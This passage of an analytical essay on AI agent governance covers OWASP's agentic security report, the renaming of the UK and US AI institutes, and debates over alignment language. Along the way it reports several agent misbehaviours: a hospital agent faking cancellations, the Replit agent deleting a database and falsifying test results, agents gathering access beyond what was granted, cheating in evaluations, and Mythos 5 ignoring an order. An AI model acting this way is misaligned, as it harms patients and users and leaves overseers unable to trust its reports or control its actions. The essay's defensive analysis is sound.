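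The fourth premise is therefore false about damage but largely true about the model. With the code in place, the agent can no longer invent cancellations, but it still behaves as though its goal is to keep lists short. It may start telling patients not to book. Worse, a rule that works silently can hide the problem. If the appointment system rejected 400 attempted cancellations in a month and nobody read the log, the hospital would think its agent was behaving well. If the hospital sent the log to the model's developer, the developer would have good evidence of a habit that only training can correct.

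Controls on single actions also miss harm that builds up slowly. The insider that Mallah describes gathers data, credentials and influence through steps that are each permitted. An agent might keep a contact list from one task and a password from another, and after six months hold far more access than anyone decided to give it. Mallah advises organisations to treat this accumulation as a warning sign even if no alarm has gone off. Security teams already review what human staff have accumulated, and the same practice could detect accumulation by an agent without anyone having to establish its motive.

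### OWASP's case for joining safety and security

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* contains the ranking by advisories. According to Help Net Security, the first edition, from July 2025, described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites documented flaws, vendors' warnings or breach reports for nearly every kind of agent risk. OWASP concludes that separate teams can no longer handle AI safety and AI security for systems that act autonomously on production data.

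The main example is Replit's agent, which deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Nobody had attacked the agent, but an attacker who hijacked it could have used the same permissions to do the same damage. According to Cybersecurity News, OWASP considers a single over-permissive design both a safety flaw and a security gap. OWASP therefore wants companies to govern, monitor and respond to both kinds of failure together, instead of using disconnected taxonomies and escalation paths.

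OWASP places this shared work in what it calls the deployment layer. *Securing AI Agents Means Following Behavior, Not Boundaries*, by Geordie, a security vendor that reviewed the report, describes this layer as the agent's architecture, its permissions and the setting in which it operates. Approval at launch is not enough, because an agent picks up new context and tools as it works. OWASP recommends monitors that compare an agent's actions with its stated plan, and ways to stop it within seconds. Human review of every action would not work for an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour.

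Reporting deadlines are another reason for a joint team. Help Net Security notes that EU rules give financial firms four hours to notify the authorities of a major incident, and that a wider EU cybersecurity law requires an early warning within 24 hours. Working out whether an attacker or the agent itself caused the damage can take much longer. A company that has to settle that question before deciding which team should respond could miss the deadline.

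The Replit example only partly supports OWASP's conclusion. Separate databases would have prevented the deletion under either cause, but not the invented people or the false test results, because a programming agent must be able to write data and report on its work. Help Net Security writes that containing the safety failure and closing the security gap are the same job. That is true for limiting what the agent can access, but not for keeping it honest. Comparing the agent's actions with an announced plan would help only if the plan was honest.

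Merging two teams could also make the neglect worse. If the joint team inherits the security team's tests and targets, it will keep measuring attack success rates and may no longer track whether the agent's reports are true. OWASP's proposal would be safer with at least one measure that doesn't involve an attacker, such as the share of an agent's reports found to be false when checked.

### The renaming of the safety institutes

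In 2025, two governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

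Much of the criticism in Britain was about harms the government had just excluded from AISI's remit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was concerned about the exclusion of bias. That is a fair complaint about discrimination in, say, welfare decisions, but it isn't evidence that misalignment was neglected. AISI launched an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research five months after it dropped "safety" from its name, and in 2026 its staff produced the detailed investigation of Mythos 5.

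The American change was more openly political. When the US institute became CAISI in June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that censorship and regulation had been used under the guise of national security. His department wanted CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and malign influence. Wired had reported in March that NIST had dropped "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members of the institute's research consortium and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority.

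Critics could reasonably worry that "demonstrable" would exclude misalignment, since most of the evidence for it came from laboratory experiments. CAISI's early work gave this worry some support. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models covered hijacking, jailbreaking, Chinese political narratives, ability and cost, but did not look for unintended aims. But CAISI has since studied a form of specification gaming. Mallah cites its work on agents that cheat in evaluations, for example by searching for the answers or overloading the test infrastructure.

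Events at NIST are some evidence against the idea that an institute's name determines what it works on. NIST dropped misalignment from its list of generative AI risks in July 2024, when its institute still had "Safety" in its name. CAISI brought the subject back in its request for comments 18 months later, after "Safety" had been removed from the name. The evidence officials were willing to accept seems to have mattered more than the name, and that evidence had grown considerably in between.

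### The charge against alignment language

Some people make the opposite complaint, that talk of alignment distracts from faults engineers already know how to fix. For example, the Replit agent's remark that it had "panicked" draws attention to its state of mind, when the immediate fault was that a test environment could reach live data. Replit didn't need to settle why the agent had acted as it did before it began separating the databases.

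Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more generally in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, so training alone cannot make the model safe. In a later essay they recommended ordinary engineering controls, including least privilege, monitoring and fail-safes, and treated catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

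They are right about where many defences belong, but their email example concerns misuse, in which the missing information is about the user. The hospital's agent had all the information it needed, including that the patients had not cancelled, but it recorded that they had. The PocketOS case also shows what can happen when companies correct only the permissions. Nine months after Replit promised its changes, another company's agent ran into an obstacle at a different host and again tried to fix it by deleting something. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Each host can fix its own permissions, but a model that tends to guess will have that tendency at every host.

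A second version of the complaint is that alignment language encourages people to trust the model. Customers may hear "aligned" as a guarantee and relax the limits on its access. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that commenters explicitly rejected "the model will refuse" as a control, and that two of them, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. Mallah, who takes misalignment as seriously as any commenter, also wants organisations to treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone has verified that they can be trusted. The complaint therefore applies much more to "aligned" as a sales claim than to alignment research, which has produced much of the evidence against trusting models.

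Experts can make the mistake too. In its July 2026 test, AISI relied on alignment training instead of telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. Its investigators later tried an explicit order, but that did not always stop Mythos 5, so AISI would also have needed to limit the agents' internet access.
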